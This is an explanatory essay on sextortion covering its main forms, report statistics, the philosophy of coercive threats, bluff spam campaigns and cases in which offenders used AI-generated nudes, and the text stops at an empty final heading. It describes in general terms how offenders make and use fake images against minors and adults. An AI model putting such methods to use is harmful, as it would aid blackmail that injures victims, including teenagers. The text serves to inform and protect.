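# Sextortion by Threat: Synthetic Images, Bluffs and What AI Models Should Do

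## What sextortion is and where AI comes in

Sextortion is blackmail in which an offender threatens to share nude or sexual pictures or video of someone unless that person pays, sends more images, performs sexual acts or otherwise complies. Anti-corruption campaigners also use the word when officials, teachers or employers demand sex in return for a permit, a grade or a job, but researchers who study image-based abuse treat that as a different subject.

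There is less research on sextortion than the press coverage suggests. Ray and Henry's (2024) scoping review *Sextortion*, a survey of existing studies, narrowed 1,038 search results to 24 empirical studies. These studies generally define sextortion as a threat to share intimate images, combined with a demand. But one study counted only demands for sex, another counted only demands for money, and two included threats to reveal things other than images, such as evidence that someone had visited a pornographic site.

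Two terms help in comparing cases. The *lever* is what the offender threatens to use against the person, and the *demand* is what he wants in return for not acting. AI mostly changes the lever, and some newer definitions already allow for this. *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (NCJTC, 2026), a training sheet for US police, covers real, stolen and AI-generated images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) goes further and counts threats to create a false image as well as threats to distribute one. It does so only where the offender wants money, which would exclude many offenders.

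### The main forms

Sextortion for money gets most of the public attention and accounts for many reports to abuse tip lines. Most of the figures come from the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that reviews reports and makes them available to police. The offenders are usually strangers who pose as a romantic interest, and many work in loose criminal networks. In *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, the head of NCMEC's Exploited Children Division told the US Senate that the typical target is a boy between 14 and 17 (Coffren, 2025). For its *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), the child-safety nonprofit Thorn worked with NCMEC to search more than 15 million CyberTipline reports from 2020 to 2023 for sextortion cases. Boys of that age made up 90% of the victims they detected, and 47% of the reports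 had ties to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire.

Other offenders want more images, or sexual acts. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) drew on a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, of whom 285 had experienced sextortion as minors. Among those victims, 39% had faced a demand for more sexual images, 31% a demand to meet in person and 22% a demand for money. Girls and LGBTQ+ respondents were the most likely to face demands for images, while boys were the most likely to face demands for money.

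A partner or former partner may want control. Such offenders use the threat to stop someone from leaving, seeking custody of children or applying for a protective order, as Ray and Henry describe. A quarter of the victims in Thorn's survey had faced a demand to stay in a relationship or return to one. In these cases the image is often real, and the victim often shared it willingly.

In a smaller and very violent variant, online groups coerce children, demanding that they hurt themselves or others. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists more than 3,000 reports of this for the year.

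The form of sextortion that looks most common depends on the data source. Most of the quantitative studies that Ray and Henry reviewed found that offenders were more often partners or other people the victim knew than strangers, while tip-line data show the reverse. Part of the difference probably reflects a real change, since the surge in financial cases began around the end of 2021 and many of the studies are older. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 61% of victims knew the offender only online and 36% knew the offender offline. Another part is probably due to visibility, because a platform is much more likely to notice one account that sends the same message to many boys than a boyfriend who threatens his partner.

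### An ordinary case, in order

For FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), reporters from the Associated Press and FRONTLINE spoke to both the victim and the offender, a Nigerian student in his early twenties who shared his chat history. The teenager believed he was talking to a girl and sent a nude photo. The offender immediately demanded money and threatened to post the picture to the boy's family, friends and boss. The boy said he sent $500 and asked whether they were done, but the blackmail continued.

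In the first stage, *contact*, the offender opens a fake account, approaches the target on a social platform and soon moves the conversation somewhere more private. A conversational model, an AI system that answers in text or speech, could help the offender by writing the invented person's messages in fluent English and keeping many conversations going at once. The provider (the company that runs a model and sets its rules) can train the model to refuse such work. It can also run a classifier, a program that sorts messages, images or accounts into categories such as coercive or not.

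Next the offender needs something to threaten the target with. In the older pattern he had to obtain a real image, which was the uncertain part of the crime because the target had to reply, believe the story and send something. Among the reports in Thorn's analysis that indicated how the offender got the image, 70% showed signs that he had sent pictures in exchange. Other offenders record a video call, take a screenshot of a disappearing message or break into an account.

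AI removes this step. With an image model, a system that makes or edits pictures or video, an offender can turn an ordinary photo from a social media page into a false nude. According to Ding and colleagues, this takes a single image and a few minutes. As Coffren told the Senate, the offender no longer has to engage with a child and deceive them into sending anything. He also needs less contact with the victim, only a way to deliver a message. The standard advice never to send a nude therefore protects people less than it did. Many of the young people in Thorn's survey felt safe partly because they avoided sharing explicit images.

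The *demand* and *threat* usually come together, and they come quickly when the offender is a stranger. Among victims in the same survey who had knowingly shared an image, 29% of those who knew the offender only online received a threat within a day, compared with 7% of those who knew the offender offline. Offenders who want money send dozens of messages in an hour, set deadlines and show that they know who the target's friends and relatives are.

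AI probably adds least at this stage. Thorn found offenders using the same wording on different victims, as if from a script, and such scripts circulate openly online and among friends, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). If a conversational model refuses to write a threat, someone who already has a working script loses little. The refusal should matter more for a beginner, or for a former partner who wants a message tailored to one person.

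The next stage is *compliance or refusal*. Paying often doesn't stop the demands, though estimates of how often vary widely. Of the victims in Thorn's report data who mentioned paying, 27% described further demands. A Canadian study of posts on a Reddit support forum, which Ray and Henry include in their review, found further demands in 93% of the cases where victims had sent money. Neither figure is a reliable overall rate, because people post on a support forum when they are still in trouble, while a report to a tip line may go in before the second demand arrives. Where the demand is sexual, compliance gives the offender more material to threaten with, and 18% of the victims in Thorn's survey had sent further images. The victim may also ask a conversational model what to do at this stage.

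In Thorn's survey, 17% of victims knew that the offender had carried out a threat. The share was 33% among those who knew the offender offline and 8% among those who knew the offender only online. Older studies in Ray and Henry's review found that offenders had shared the images in between a quarter and half of cases. The harm can be extreme whether or not the image gets out. Coffren counts more than three dozen teenage boys who have died by suicide since 2021 after financial sextortion.

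NCMEC runs Take It Down, a free service for people who fear that an intimate image of them from before they turned 18 may be online. Participating platforms can find and remove copies of the image by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from it and so can't be made without an image.

### Four levers

Sorted by what the offender actually holds, the levers come to four.

| Lever | What the offender has | What he needed beforehand |
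|---|---|---|
| Real image | A genuine intimate image of the person | The image itself, through an exchange, a relationship, secret recording or theft |
| Synthetic intimate image | A false nude or sexual picture or video, made or altered with software | An ordinary photo |
| Claimed image | No intimate image of the person, only the statement that he has one | A way to reach the person |
| Threat to create | No intimate image yet, only the statement that he can make one | A way to reach the person, and perhaps an ordinary photo |

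In a *threat-only case*, the offender's leverage is a claimed image or a threat to create an image. Someone else's nude passed off as the victim's also counts as a claimed image, because the offender has no intimate image of the person he is threatening. This tactic is common. In Thorn's survey, 23% of victims had faced it, compared with 13% who had faced an AI-made nude.

Sextortionists were bluffing before image models existed. One Swiss study in Ray and Henry's review examined more than 4.3 million sextortion spam emails, in which the sender typically claims to hold a compromising recording. The spammers had collected about $1.3 million in Bitcoin over 11 months. The threat to create a fake sexual image depends most on AI, since it works only if the target believes that a stranger could make a convincing one. NCMEC's public guidance page, *Sextortion*, already lists this threat among offenders'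 tactics.

### The scale, and what the counts can show

NCMEC received more than 36,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025, according to NCMEC (2026). Coffren's testimony, half a year earlier, put the 2024 figure at more than 33,000. FRONTLINE reported that the 2026 total had passed 40,000 by August, a pace that would bring it above 60,000 by the end of the year. Reports of all kinds of sextortion exceeded 80,000 in 2025. In the UK, under-18s can ask for their own images to be removed through Report Remove, run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline. IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* identified 394 sextortion cases in 2025, 98% of them from boys. The 2026 total is already higher, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

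Report counts include only what someone noticed and reported. Nearly all CyberTipline reports come from companies, which sent about 21.2 million in 2025, while the public sent about 170,000. Five companies accounted for more than three quarters of the company reports. The total therefore changes when the law or a few companies' reporting practices change. In May 2024 the REPORT Act required US platforms to report online enticement, the category that includes sextortion. Enticement reports rose from 546,000 in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2025. Coffren attributes most of the earlier part of that rise to the Act.

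Counts can also fall for artificial reasons. NCMEC's overall total dropped by about 7 million in 2024, even after adjusting for a change in how it bundles duplicates. Souras, testifying for NCMEC before a House committee, warned that this did not mean fewer crimes. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message, was part of the cause. Thorn also traced an apparent dip in sextortion reports in early 2023 largely to slower reporting by Facebook and Instagram, where the median lag had grown to more than a month by that August.

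Many cases are missing from the totals because victims don't report them. In most of the studies that Ray and Henry reviewed, fewer than one victim in five had gone to the police. The UK figure also misses cases because IWF analysts label a case as sextortion only if the child mentions it or the image shows it. NCMEC counts only minors, so the totals include almost no adults threatened by a partner.

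The financial series still helps show the direction of the trend. The REPORT Act was in force throughout 2025 and 2026, so it can't by itself explain the latest rise, although better detection might explain some of it. Surveys can capture cases that platforms miss, but their estimates vary widely. Ray and Henry found rates of 2.6% to 5.0% among young people and 4.0% to 18.7% among adults. Newer surveys report higher rates: nearly 15% of US middle and high school students in research that FRONTLINE cites, 20% of the teenagers in Thorn's survey, and more than one in ten Australians aged 16 to 18 in a government study cited in the Albany Advertiser's *Big tech failing to detect sextortion with Australian cases continuing to rise*. Some of that increase is surely real, but Thorn also counted threats involving images that other people might merely believe show the victim, which a narrower question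 would miss.

NCMEC's published totals do not break down cases by what the offender used as leverage. The closest figure is Coffren's count of 75 reports of financial sextortion involving generative AI in the first half of 2025, which covers only reports from the public.

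## Why a threat can harm when no image exists

In a threat-only case, the offender has no intimate image of the person he threatens. The harm he can do depends on how threats work, which philosophers have described in some detail.

### The parts of a threat

Most modern discussion starts from "Coercion", an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. He listed the conditions under which one person coerces another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* gives a simplified version with six of them. Applied to sextortion, they are:

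1. The offender wants to keep the target from refusing him.
2. He communicates a claim to the target.
3. According to the claim, he will answer a refusal with something that makes refusing less attractive than complying.
4. The target finds the claim credible.
5. The target does not refuse.
6. Part of the target's reason is to make the announced consequence less likely.

The list includes the lever and the demand, along with two other parts. The *condition* links the demand to the lever by stating that the offender will use the lever if the target refuses and implying that he won't if the target complies. *Credibility* is the target's belief that he can and will use it. None of these parts requires the offender to have an image. His claim only has to convince the target, and the encyclopedia entry counts a bluff as the same technique.

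Under Nozick's last two conditions, a threat counts as coercion only if it succeeds. Most philosophers who have written about this agree with him. On this view, a boy who blocks the offender and pays nothing has faced only attempted coercion. He may still spend weeks afraid of what will appear online, so a threat can harm someone without coercing him.

*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) disputes Nozick's starting point. It uses the term "pressure" approach for accounts like his, which locate coercion in the pressure a threat puts on someone's will, and proposes a rival account based on the coercer's power to enforce his demands. A spammer with no compromising material on anyone fits the rival account poorly, because he has no power to enforce anything. But the disagreement is about what to call his conduct, and the people who pay him lose their money either way.

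### Warnings, insults and lawful demands

A warning can describe the same consequence as a threat, but a person who makes a threat says he will bring that consequence about himself. When NCMEC tells teenagers that strangers may make fake nudes of them, it may frighten some of them, but it isn't going to make the pictures and wants nothing in return. The two are harder to tell apart when someone claims to have found an image and offers to get it taken down for a fee. If he controls whether the image goes out, he is making a threat in the form of a warning.

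Someone who mocks a woman's body may hurt her badly, but an insult has no condition attached, so she can't prevent anything by doing what he wants. The same is true if he says he will make a fake nude of her but asks for nothing. This is a threat in the ordinary sense, and she has good reason to be afraid, but without a demand it isn't sextortion.

Lawful demands are harder to separate from coercive threats because they can have the same four parts. An electricity company's warning letter has a lever (the supply), a demand (payment of the bill), a condition and credibility. Philosophers distinguish the two by comparing what happens to someone who refuses with a *baseline*, meaning how things would normally have gone. A robber's victim would normally keep both her purse and her health, so the robber's proposal makes refusal worse than normal and counts as a coercive threat. Customers who don't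 pay their bills normally lose their supply, so the company's letter isn't coercive. People don't normally find that a stranger has published sexual pictures of them, so sextortion is coercive, as robbery is.

The word "normally" is ambiguous, which matters when blackmail goes on for a long time. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for some service. The proposal is an offer if "normally" refers to what usually happens, but a threat if it refers to what ought to happen. Nozick chose the second meaning because the slave himself would prefer what ought to happen. Likewise, an offender who has harassed someone for months and now asks $50 for a quiet week is making a threat, even though the victim has come to expect the harassment.

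Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) sets a stricter test. Refusing must leave the person worse off than he ought to be, and he must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Sextortion easily passes the first part. The second is less clear, since victims are usually advised to stop replying and not to pay, which suggests that refusing is often reasonable. Wertheimer thinks this depends on the circumstances, and a 15-year-old alone at night with a deadline on his phone is less able to refuse than an adult who can call a lawyer. The test matters mainly for deciding how far to hold people responsible for what they did under a threat, and someone who paid when he could reasonably have refused is still harmed by losing the money.

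### The argument

The case for taking threat-only cases seriously has three premises:

1. People act on what they believe someone can and will do to them.
2. A person can believe that an offender has an intimate image, or could make one, although no image exists.
3. Fear, payment and self-harm can follow from that belief before anyone releases anything.

If all three premises hold, a threat can harm whether or not there is an image. It doesn't follow that empty threats are common, or that they do as much damage as releasing an image. Few people would dispute that we act on our beliefs, so the argument depends mainly on the other two premises, which are factual claims. Mass e-mail campaigns offer the best evidence that people will pay over an image that doesn't exist. The evidence on fear and self-harm comes from surveys and interviews.

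### Millions of bluffs

The sextortion spam that began to spread in 2018 is close to a test of what a bluff alone can do. In the usual version, the sender claims to have broken into the recipient's computer and recorded him watching pornography. Cisco Talos, a security research group, examined two of these campaigns in 2018 and reported that the senders had no compromising material on anyone, yet had taken in about $146,000 in roughly 60 days.

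Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) traced payments on a larger scale in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, the study in Ray and Henry's review that covered 4.3 million e-mails and 11 months of payments. They extracted the Bitcoin addresses from messages that a commercial spam filter had caught between October 2018 and February 2019, then looked up payments to those addresses on Bitcoin's public ledger. To avoid counting unrelated money, they excluded transfers among the spammers' own addresses and amounts outside the range demanded in the e-mails. A stricter version also excluded transfers that looked like someone moving their own savings. This left between 2,252 and 2,346 payments, averaging about $577. They estimated that renting a network of infected computers to send the spam would have cost about $110,000 over the same 11 months, less than a tenth of the takings.

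In *A quick look at sextortion at scale*, Kopriva (2025) analysed 1,909 messages, most of them from a French colleague's collection.

| Study | Messages sent | Payment addresses | Addresses that received money | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | August to October 2018 | 58,611 | 83 | About $146,000 |
| Paquet-Clouston and colleagues | September 2018 to February 2019 | 12,533 | 245 | $1.30 to $1.35 million |
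| Kopriva | June 2021 to August 2025 | 205 | 148 | About 17 bitcoin, or $1.9 million at September 2025 prices |

The share of addresses that received money goes from well under 1% to 72%, but that doesn't mean people became easier to fool, because senders spread their messages over addresses in different ways and nobody knows how many people received each one. For the same reason, none of these studies can give the proportion of recipients who paid. The filter had stopped every message that Paquet-Clouston and colleagues collected, so the payments came from people who had received other copies. Kopriva's dollar figure also overstates what the payments were worth when people made them, because Bitcoin was worth much less during most of those four years than in September 2025.

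The trick may be becoming less effective, as Kopriva hopes, but the data are too limited to show it. In an earlier post, Kopriva (2025) found that 40% of 15 addresses from the most recent year received no money, compared with 28% in the larger collection. With only 15 addresses, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in five, and the newest addresses had also had less time to collect money.

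Because the senders had no image, they needed another way to make the threat believable. Many messages quoted one of the recipient's passwords. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues checked a sample of those passwords and found about half in databases that hackers had already leaked. TechRadar reports that more recent versions include the target's home address or phone number. It is unclear how much these details help. The spammers didn't ask for a larger sum when they had a password, and they reused payment addresses across campaigns, so they probably couldn't tell which version worked best.

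Recipients who learn that the e-mail is a bluff have little left to fear. Fortune (2019) describes a shareholder in a company about to go public who was badly frightened by one of these e-mails. An acquaintance asked the head of a security firm for help and was told that the e-mail was fake and that the man should delete it and go to sleep.

That remedy works when an offender claims to have an image, but it does nothing when the offender threatens to create one. The victim already knows that no image exists and fears what the offender could do next.

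### Fear before any release

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) contains some of the few first-hand accounts of such threats. In June 2024 the researchers interviewed 25 adults in Australia by audio call, 15 of whom were victims of abuse with synthetic intimate images and 10 of whom had committed it. Eight victims had faced a threat to create an image and seven a threat to share one. Nine reported that someone had created an image and eight that someone had shared one.

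One of the eight, whom the researchers call Zara, had turned down a friend who was romantically interested in her. He threatened to make naked pictures of her and send them to other people. He told her nobody would be able to tell they were fake, and he would say she had sent them to him herself. Zara thought he wanted revenge and wanted her to feel helpless. She was too embarrassed to go to the police, and she tried not to think about it or tell anyone.

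Her case fits the argument well. She was afraid without seeing any image, because she believed her friend could make one. But by her account, he demanded nothing. If he had used that fear to demand that she go out with him, it would have been sextortion. Four other victims did face demands for money from people they had met online.

The counts don't show how common these experiences are. A recruitment company invited people from its own database, and of the 33 volunteers who met the criteria, 25 took part for a small payment. Flynn and colleagues do not claim that the group represents Australia, and they note that it includes unusually few cases involving partners. The four categories also overlap, since 15 people reported 32 experiences between them, so the eight threats to create an image are not eight threat-only cases. None of the ten offenders described threatening to create an image.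 All ten had made and shared images, and one had also threatened to share them.

Surveys reach more people but ask less precise questions. *Prevalence and risk factors for nonconsensual distribution of intimate images* (Brighi, Amadori and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,047 Italian adults online between April 2021 and July 2022. In the survey, 141 people (6.8%) said that someone had threatened to spread sexual images of them, and 66 (3.3%) said that someone had shared such images without consent. Even if all 66 had also been threatened, 75 people had faced a threat without learning of any release. But the two experiences were strongly associated, so a threat is also a sign that a release may follow.

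Twenty-six of the 141 thought the person threatening them wanted to keep or resume a relationship, and about as many thought the person wanted money. Another 22 saw the threat as revenge and 12 as entertainment for the person's friends, so a good number of threats in this survey, like the one to Zara, came with no demand. The sample was self-selected, because the researchers advertised the survey on social media as a study of revenge porn, which would attract people with something to report. They also asked about threats to spread "your images", so someone who faced only a threat to create images might well have answered no.

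Neither of these studies measured how badly the threats affected people. The best source on that is Thorn's 2025 survey, in which 15% of victims had responded to the threats by physically hurting themselves and 7% by paying. The self-harm figure was 28% among LGBTQ+ victims and 10% among other victims.

Those figures include people whose images did get out. The comparison is cleaner for the 177 victims who knew the offender only online. Of these, 13% had hurt themselves, but only 8% knew that he had carried out a threat. Even if everyone in that 8% had hurt themselves, about one victim in twenty, or only about nine people, did so without knowing of a release, so a release can't have been the cause. Some of them may have been obeying an order, since 8% of the 177 said that the offender had demanded self-harm. That would still be harm before release, but it would have come from the demand and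 not from despair about the image.

*The impacts of sexual extortion on minors* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025), an Australian review of 12 mostly American studies, found fear, shame and helplessness throughout. In one survey it includes, about 29% of people who had faced sextortion as minors had sought medical or mental health care because of it, and more than a quarter had been threatened for over six months. In another, the threats continued for 64% of those who complied. Offenders shared the images in only a minority of cases, so most of this fear concerned something that did not happen, or had not happened yet.

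This evidence does not measure threat-only cases separately. One of the studies that Wolbers and colleagues reviewed counts only images that the offender already has. Thorn broke down its self-harm figures by age, gender, sexual orientation and relationship to the offender, but not by what the offender used as leverage. So nobody has shown that victims of a bluff suffer as much as victims whose real pictures are in someone's hands. When the offender claims to have an image, it is fairly safe to infer similar harm, because a victim who believes the bluff is in the same state of mind as one whose offender really has the picture. The inference is weaker when the offender threatens to create an image, because the target knows that nothing exists yet. They may feel less urgency, or may feel that there is no way to make the danger end.

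### Three objections

A threat is believable only if the image could exist, and without image models Zara's friend would probably have frightened nobody. But the image doesn't have to exist already, and one can now be made of almost anyone who has posted a photo. One offender told Flynn and colleagues that he had simply searched for a website and put a picture in. Offenders who threaten to create an image are therefore rarely bluffing about their ability to do it, though they may not bother. A single provider can't do much to make these threats less believable by having its own image model refuse, because the target only has to believe that some tool somewhere will make the image.

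A bluff about an image can work if the recipient believes the image could exist. The spammers of 2018 relied on the fact that many people watch pornography on a computer with a camera, so recipients who remembered doing so could believe the claim.

Release is probably often worse than a threat alone. A release can't be undone, copies may circulate for years, and Wolbers and colleagues found accounts of deep humiliation among victims whose images got out. The threat still does harm, because people fear how bad release would be. Someone with limited time should usually deal first with images that are already spreading, since that harm is greater for each victim. But at least half of the Italians who had faced a threat knew of no release, and a milder harm that reaches many more people can add up to more harm overall.

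Making a false nude and threatening someone with one are separate wrongs, and the threat is not secondary. Someone who secretly makes a false nude of a colleague wrongs her even if he shows it to nobody and she never finds out, but she feels no fear because she doesn't know about it. Zara was afraid even though she knew of no finished picture. An offender who makes an image and then uses it to threaten someone commits both wrongs. Anyone who looks only for images will therefore miss the cases that consist entirely of words, however a particular country's law treats them.

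### Will common fakes weaken blackmail?

A more hopeful argument is that the problem will shrink by itself. If anyone can make a fake nude in a minute, anyone can claim that a nude is fake, and even an offender with a real image loses leverage. This argument has some merit, because blackmail with intimate images works largely through what other people will think, and widespread fakes give them a reason to doubt that an image is real.

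But as fakes spread, the audience becomes less sure that an image is real, and the target becomes more sure that the offender can produce one. Twenty years ago, a woman who had never posed for a nude photo could ignore a stranger who said he had one. Today he may well have a fake one, or may be able to make one by this evening. So common fakes might weaken threats to release a real image while strengthening threats in which the offender claims to have an image or says he will create one.

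A victim can claim that a real image is fake, but she has to lie, perhaps to her parents, and a former partner may have messages that prove her wrong. If the image is synthetic, her denial is true, but she still has to convince the particular people who receive it. Zara's friend anticipated this, so he planned to say that she had sent him the pictures.

Suppose, though, that denial worked perfectly because every false image carried a permanent mark, which every viewer immediately recognized as proof that software had made it. A man threatens to send such an image of a teacher to all her colleagues unless she pays him. Her reputation is safe in the narrow sense that nobody will think she posed for it. Does she have any reason to pay?

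Many people in her place would think so. Her colleagues would still have looked at a sexual picture with her face on it, and she would have to meet them on Monday knowing that. The man would have shown that he could do this to her against her will, and could do it again. A sexual drawing of her, passed around the staff room, would harm her in much the same way, though nobody mistakes a drawing for a photograph. The threat loses all its force only if neither she nor her colleagues care about such pictures. So the hopeful argument depends on people becoming indifferent to false nudes, which is a much bigger change than learning to recognise them.

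The interviews by Flynn and colleagues include a similar situation. Some of the men had made false sexual images of male friends as jokes. One of them, called Idris, made an image of a friend whom others teased for seeming gay. He relied on the same distinction as the hopeful argument, that an image does harm when its maker passes it off as real but not when it is clearly a joke. This is hard to accept given his motive, because he was adding to the teasing, which didn't depend on anyone believing the picture. The interviews didn't include the friends, so how they felt is unknown.

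The idea that a false image does little harm can also make things worse for the person in it. Flynn and colleagues note that officials gave this reason for excluding synthetic images from the law on intimate images in England and Wales until 2023. They also cite a US survey in which people who found it acceptable to create false images of others most often justified it by saying it did no real harm. Three of the 15 victims in their own study tried to report to the police, who took no action. The police told one of them to change her phone number and another just to delete the photo.

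## Cases in which a synthetic image was made

Offenders were using false images for sextortion before current image models existed. In 2021 Cybertip.ca, Canada's tip line for the online sexual exploitation of children, described a new tactic in which offenders put a young person's face into a nude or sexual photo or video, then demanded money or gift cards. Some also followed the young person's friends and relatives on Facebook or Instagram to show that they could carry out the threat.

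The FBI followed with a US warning on 5 June 2023, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* (2023). By that April, more victims were telling the bureau that offenders had threatened them with fakes. The offenders made these from social media posts, photos they had asked the victim for, or video chats they had captured. They typically wanted either payment or real sexual images, and an offender who gets real images no longer needs the fake. The FBI gave no figures. It kept the older definition of sextortion, coercing someone into providing explicit pictures and then threatening to share them, which doesn't strictly fit a victim who never provided any.

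Cybertip.ca returned to the subject on 6 October 2026, warning that offenders used to trick or press young people into sending explicit images but were "increasingly bypassing this step" and making fakes with AI, often from only a profile picture. Many of the young victims had paid in a panic. Desai (2026) reported in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* that teenagers had told the tip line the photos came from platforms such as Instagram, Telegram, X and Discord.

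The tip line gave no figures for "increasingly" or "many". Earlier, in July 2024, an Alberta police officer told CTV News, for *'Tip of the iceberg'*, that she knew of a few cases in which the child swore they had never sent an intimate image.

### After a video call

Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 victims in Australia, four of whom described sextortion for money by someone they had met online. None of the four had done anything sexual with that person. The researchers describe two of the cases in detail.

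Flynn and colleagues describe a woman they call Zainab, who had a friendly, non-sexual video call with a woman she had met on Facebook. After the call, she received false sexual images and videos of herself through Facebook Messenger, with a threat to send them to her Facebook friends unless she paid. Flynn and colleagues don't report whether she did. They also report that she learned from someone else that a false image of her was on Reddit, but they don't make clear whether it came from the same offender.

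A man referred to as Lincoln had a Skype call with someone who tried to get him to undress. He refused, ended the call and blocked the caller. The offender then made a fake nude from a photo on his Facebook page and messaged him on WhatsApp to demand money. Lincoln refused to pay, and the offender sent the picture to at least one of his friends.

Lincoln had followed nearly all the standard advice. He sent nothing, blocked the stranger and didn't pay, and the picture went out anyway. His case still doesn't justify paying, because few offenders who know their victims only online seem to carry out the threat, and paying often leads to more demands. A few years earlier, an offender whose target had refused to undress could probably only have bluffed, but this one had a fake image to use.

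Neither case quite matches the pattern that Cybertip.ca described in 2026. Both offenders still made contact and held a video call, and skipped only the step in which the victim has to do something compromising.

### A death in Kentucky

Elijah Heacock, a teenager in Kentucky, died by suicide in early 2025, shortly after receiving a text message that demanded $3,000. According to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*, the message came with an AI-generated nude of him and a threat to send it to his friends and family. His parents, who had never heard the word "sextortion", learned of the threat only when they found the messages on his phone.

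The Barren County sheriff's office confirmed that it was investigating the death but would not discuss details, according to The Manchester Enterprise's *Officials investigating possible sextortion case after teen's death*. Elijah's mother said a detective looked at the phone at the hospital and quickly concluded that the case should go to the FBI. The FBI would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither report identifies the sender or explains how he made the image, so the public account of the image seems to come mainly from the family.

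### Letters and e-mails to officials in Singapore

In March and April 2024 more than 170 people in Singapore reported receiving extortion letters by post. The senders had taken each recipient's face from a public source and put it into a sexual photograph, the Singapore Police Force reported in *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024). The letters threatened consequences unless the recipient wrote to an e-mail address. One recipient, aged 50, did so and lost S$20,000. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, and two other members of parliament were among the recipients who went to the police, according to Bernama's *Singapore Fm, Several Mps Receive Letters With Fake Distasteful Images, Threats* (2024).

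A second wave came by e-mail that November and reached more than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies. *Singaporean ministers among over 100 victims of blackmail over deepfake images* (Chiu and Lim, 2024) reported that ministers were again among them. The sender claimed to have a compromising video, attached a supposed screenshot from it, and demanded 50,000 USDT (about $50,000), a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024), everyone had received the same text and the same image with a different face each time, and the faces were apparently taken from sites such as LinkedIn. Nobody had reported losing money by 28 November. Members of Hong Kong's Legislative Council had received similar e-mails a few days before.

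These e-mails used a synthetic intimate screenshot to make people believe in a video that the senders only claimed to have. The spammers of 2018 had used leaked passwords for the same purpose. The trick is weak against people who can talk to each other about the e-mails, because a hundred colleagues with the same picture will soon see that it is a mass mailing.

It is also unclear whether the sender used AI. The ministry called the pictures deepfakes, the popular word for realistic fakes made with AI. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Emails* (2024) describes the faces only as superimposed, and mentions AI as a reason to expect more such cases. Ordinary photo editing could have produced the same result.

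### Borrowers in India

Some Indian loan apps offer quick credit with little paperwork and very high interest. In exchange, they take identity documents and access to the borrower's phone, including its photos and contacts, as Newslaundry's *Fraud, intimidation, suicide* (2023) describes. Debt collectors have used all of this against borrowers. In The Dial's *The Dark World of Deepfaked Debt*, a borrower called Hariharan says he recognised his own face in a false sexual image from the picture the app had taken through his phone's camera when he applied for the loan. The collectors sent the image to his wife, colleagues and close friends before he could decide what to do.

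In these cases the app has already given the offender the victim's contact list, so he doesn't have to search for her friends. Paying doesn't reliably help. A woman in Mumbai began to receive threats before her loan was due and made two payments of 1,000 rupees, according to Lokmat Times' *Mumbai Loan App Horror*. Shortly afterwards, a fake nude of her reached her aunt and two of her friends.

Some of these borrowers do owe money, but the threat is still coercive. A borrower who misses a payment normally faces late fees, reminders or a court claim, and having sexual pictures sent to her aunt is far worse than any of those.

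At least 60 people in India have killed themselves after abuse and threats connected with instant loan apps, according to BBC News' *Inside the deadly instant loan app scam that blackmails with nudes* (2023). That count covers the harassment as a whole, not just collectors' threats involving altered photos.

### The South Korean "Vigilantes"

The Vigilantes were a blackmail group active on Telegram from May 2020 to January 2025. According to BBC News' *S Korea's most prolific online sex criminal sentenced to life in prison*, their leader, Kim Nok-wan, targeted women who had expressed sexual curiosity online and men who wanted to make or share deepfakes. He obtained their personal details and threatened to publish them or go to the authorities. He therefore first threatened the men over their interest in false images of other people, rather than with intimate images of themselves. That opening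 threat falls outside sextortion in the strict sense, though much of what followed was sextortion.

Kim demanded sexual images, hourly reports on what the victims were doing, and new victims. The Asia Business Daily's *Pyramid-Structured Sexual Crime Group Busted* reports that Seoul police also identified 73 suspects who had supplied synthetic images of acquaintances in order to join a chatroom. Police counted 234 victims, 159 of them teenagers.

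In November 2025, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Kim to life in prison and ten accomplices to between two and four years. It found that he had raped or assaulted 16 people, 14 of them minors. He had also made about 1,700 exploitative images or videos of some 70 victims and released about 260 of them to threaten people who refused to cooperate, according to The Independent's *South Korean rapist jailed for life over online blackmail ring*. The accomplices had been victims themselves, and the court found that they recruited others to stop their own images from circulating. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the life sentence on 10 September 2026, according to Choi (2026), *'Pastor of Sexual-Exploitation Vigilante Group' Kim Nok-wan Given Life Sentence*.

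Press reports of the trial give 261 victims, while Choi and the police give 234. None of these sources separates synthetic images from the real ones victims made under duress.

Police have accused the leaders of another Korean group of using similar bait. Financial News (2025) reports that between July 2020 and March 2021 they allegedly advertised on social media that they would make humiliating composite photos of people's acquaintances, then coerced people who responded into producing sexual material.

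An offender acting alone can also use fakes. Israeli prosecutors have indicted a 44-year-old man in Tel Aviv for blackmailing women with AI-generated sexual images, according to The Jerusalem Post's *State indicts Tel Aviv man for using AI-generated sexual images for blackmail*.

### How often teenagers face altered images

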